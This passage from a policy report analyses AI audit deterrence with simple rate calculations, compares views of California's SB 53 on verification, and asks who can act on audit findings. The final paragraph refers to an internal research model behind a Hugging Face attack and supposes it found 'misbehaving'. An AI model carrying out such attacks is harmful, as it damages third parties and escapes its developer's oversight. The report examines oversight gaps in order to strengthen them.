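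The dismissals could still lower d if other employees concluded that talking to evaluators was risky, as the three say their former colleagues did. Suppose auditors find 40% of violations in records and staff tell them about half of the rest, so d is 70%. With a reporting probability of 1, an audit rate of about 14% deters the violation in the running example. If staff stop talking to auditors, d falls to 40% and the required audit rate rises to 25%, even though the auditor's formal access has not changed. Written rules on what employees may tell an auditor would protect both sides, because staff would know what was safe to share and a company could point to the rule that someone had broken.

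### Verification under California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, holds developers to their own published commitments but does not require an audit, so it depends heavily on information from inside companies. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions.

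Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) view SB 53 more favourably in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They trace the law's approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify". In their account, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while SB 53 gives government bodies powers to verify the developers' claims. They see the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules that might soon be out of date.

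Both descriptions can be true, because a government can have the power to verify claims but no schedule for using it, as the European Commission does. If checks begin only after a leak, q is close to zero for any violation that employees do not notice or are afraid to disclose.

Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also say the state has yet to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be. That decision affects d directly, because a requirement to name the tests, the model version and the person who approves a release would give any later auditor something specific to check. The state could introduce this requirement before hiring any inspectors.

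### Who acts on a finding

Critics of outside audits argue that even an accurate finding changes nothing unless someone has the power to act on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do. An AI developer could advertise that it had passed an audit without acting on the auditor's recommendations. In the basic model, r is then high but F is close to zero.

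Supporters reply that publication can create a penalty without help from a regulator. For the earlier developer with a turnover of $40 billion, avoiding a month's delay was worth $417 million. If a yearly audit finds 80% of violations and the auditor publishes every finding, the developer complies when publication would cost it more than about $521 million in profit. At a 50% profit margin, that means losing customers who bring in 2.6% of a year's turnover. Customers are more likely to leave over a danger to themselves, such as weak security, than over a skipped test for biological weapons.

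Insurers have only the limited stake described earlier, and unless the law requires insurance, they can pressure only developers that want it. In court, a published finding could help victims show that the developer knew about a weakness, which would make future settlements more expensive. But most victims can sue only after the harm has happened, and they must still prove that the weakness caused it.

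All these pressures are weakest for models that a company uses only internally. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers who could switch to a competitor. If an auditor had found it misbehaving in June and OpenAI had chosen to carry on, only a public authority with the legal power to do so could have ordered the company to stop.
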